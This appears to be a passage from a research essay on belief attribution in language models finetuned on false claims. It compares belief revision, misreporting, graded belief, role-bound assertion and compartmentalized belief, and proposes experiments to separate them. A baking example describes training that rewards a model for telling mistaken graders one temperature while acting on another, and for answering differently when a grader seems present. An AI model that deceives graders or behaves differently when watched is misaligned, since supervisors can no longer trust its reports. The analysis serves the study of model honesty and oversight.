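Language models may not believe anything, in which case it makes no sense to ask which kind of belief they have. Sturgeon and colleagues avoid this problem by using "belief" as shorthand for what probes, challenges and follow-up questions reveal. They compare their usage to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of attributing beliefs to a system because this helps predict its behavior. In this sense, a model can have compartmentalized beliefs whether or not it has a mind. Elga and Rayo also allow for different mechanisms. They imagine a bar full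 of aliens whose minds work in completely different ways, and point out that two of them could still have the same information available for the same purpose.

This reply only works if attributing beliefs makes prediction easier. When a model has fully revised its belief, one sentence about what it believes covers all its answers. A compartmentalized model needs two or three sentences, which is still much shorter than a list of everything it might say. But if it took a forty-row table to describe how a model treats gravity, attributing beliefs to it would shorten the description by almost nothing, and it would be simpler to list the responses.

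### What each category predicts

The argument shows at most that some models have neither revised their beliefs nor misreported them. These models could still have graded beliefs or be making role-bound assertions. The table below compares all five categories. "Unprompted use" is what the model does when the matter is relevant but nobody asks about it.

| Category | Unprompted use | Related inference | Explicit critique | Removal of the role | Variance between contexts |
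|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | Implanted claim | Implanted claim | Keeps the implanted claim | No effect | Near zero |
| Misreporting | Original claim, unless someone may be checking | Original claim | Depends on the motive for misreporting | No effect | High, between statements and other tasks |
| Graded belief | Mixed or hedged | Mixed or hedged | Same mix, unless the critique adds evidence | No effect | Near zero if the tests are equally hard |
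| Role-bound assertion | Original claim outside the role | Implanted claim inside the role | Original claim once the model steps outside the role | Original claim returns | High, between the role and other settings |
| Compartmentalized belief | Whichever claim goes with the task | Whichever claim goes with the task | May differ from calculation | No effect | High, between kinds of task |
| *Tested on the gravity claim?* | Yes | Yes, in the planet estimates | Yes | No | No |

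Slocum and colleagues trained a model to follow other false claims under an instruction to pretend, and it stopped following them when the instruction was removed. The published scores for SDF models don't show the variance in the last column.

Several rows of the table are hard to tell apart in practice. A weakly held claim could produce the compartmentalized pattern if critique is a harder test than calculation. Elga and Rayo's second witness, who reverses the first one's pattern, suggests a way to distinguish weak belief from compartmentalized belief. Researchers could try to train a model that defends the inverse-cube law in critiques but calculates with the inverse-square law, perhaps on documents that argue for the false law and never apply it. If this model and one with the opposite pattern both existed, graded belief could not explain both, whichever test is harder.

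Role-bound assertion is also hard to distinguish from compartmentalized belief if training has built the role into the weights and an ordinary physics problem can trigger it. The questionnaire about identity and worldview would then be the best remaining test. Misreporting is also hard to distinguish from compartmentalized belief when assertion is its own compartment, as it is for Ron.

On the present evidence, compartmentalized belief describes the gravity model better than revision or misreporting does. Graded belief is the closest alternative, and the experiments so far can't rule it out.

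### Whether a compartmentalized answer is honest

Mistaken graders could produce compartmentalized belief as well as revision or misreporting. Suppose a model in training completes 1,000 baking tasks. In 600, it answers questions and earns a point when it agrees with graders who believe that cakes bake at 450°F. In the other 400, it controls a real oven and earns a point if the cake is good. The model earns 600 points if it switches to 450°F everywhere, 400 if it keeps 350°F everywhere, and 1,000 if it answers 450°F but sets ovens to 350°F. Training would favor this last behavior, but the score would be the same whether the model is lying to the graders or holds a different belief in each context.

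The compartments need not separate what the model says from how it sets an oven. Suppose the model uses 450°F for answers, recipes and estimates in ordinary conversation, but objects to 450°F and recommends 350°F when someone asks it to check a recipe for errors. Its conversational answer still seems sincere, because a sincere assertion states what the speaker believes, and the model is relying on 450°F at the time. Similarly, Lewis wouldn't have been lying if he had given someone on Nassau Street wrong directions.

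A model's ordinary answers can be sincere even if it would retract them under scrutiny. The answers it gives under scrutiny aren't automatically its real opinion, since asking it to look for errors prompts it to find some. People sincerely say many things they would take back after checking. When a careful check would have caught the mistake, we usually call them careless rather than insincere. The same criticism fits this model, because it had the information it needed to correct itself and didn't use it.

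Sincerity is more doubtful if the cue is the presence of a grader. Suppose the model uses 450°F for everything when someone seems to be rating its work, and 350°F otherwise. It still passes the same test of sincerity, because it acts on the claim wherever it asserts it. But its answer depends on whether someone seems to be rating it, which is irrelevant to the right temperature for baking a cake.

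The grader's presence might work as a simple memory cue. Norby mentions that the letters "Sal" can help someone recall the capital of Oregon, and signs of a grader could bring up 450°F in the same way. The assertion would still be sincere. Alternatively, the model might recognize that the correct temperature is 350°F, infer that the grader prefers 450°F, and answer 450°F. Its answer would then be misreporting, and it would violate the third condition because the model would be relying on the 350°F claim to decide when to go along with the 450°F claim.

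Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by telling the model that a particular grader always bakes at 400°F, a temperature that matches neither the original claim nor the implanted one. A model that tells graders what they want to hear should switch to 400°F, while a model with a simple memory cue should stay at 450°F. Researchers would also need to attribute the same belief to someone who isn't grading, because a model that switched to 400°F for that person too might only be deferring to other people's opinions about baking.

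Even if the cue is innocent, the model isn't honest in the way a supervisor needs. She wants its answers to show what it will rely on when she isn't there, and this model's answers would mislead her about that even if each one were sincere.

Egan argues that fragmentation can be useful because it limits how far bad beliefs from an unreliable source spread through a person's reasoning and actions. By that argument, a model whose graders are mistaken about the baking temperature does better to confine their temperature to a compartment than to adopt it everywhere, since it will still bake good cakes in other settings. If the compartment depends on the kind of task, the graders can also recover the correct temperature by asking for a critique. But if it depends on the presence of a grader, the model will tell them that 450°F is right even in the critique, because that is also a graded task.
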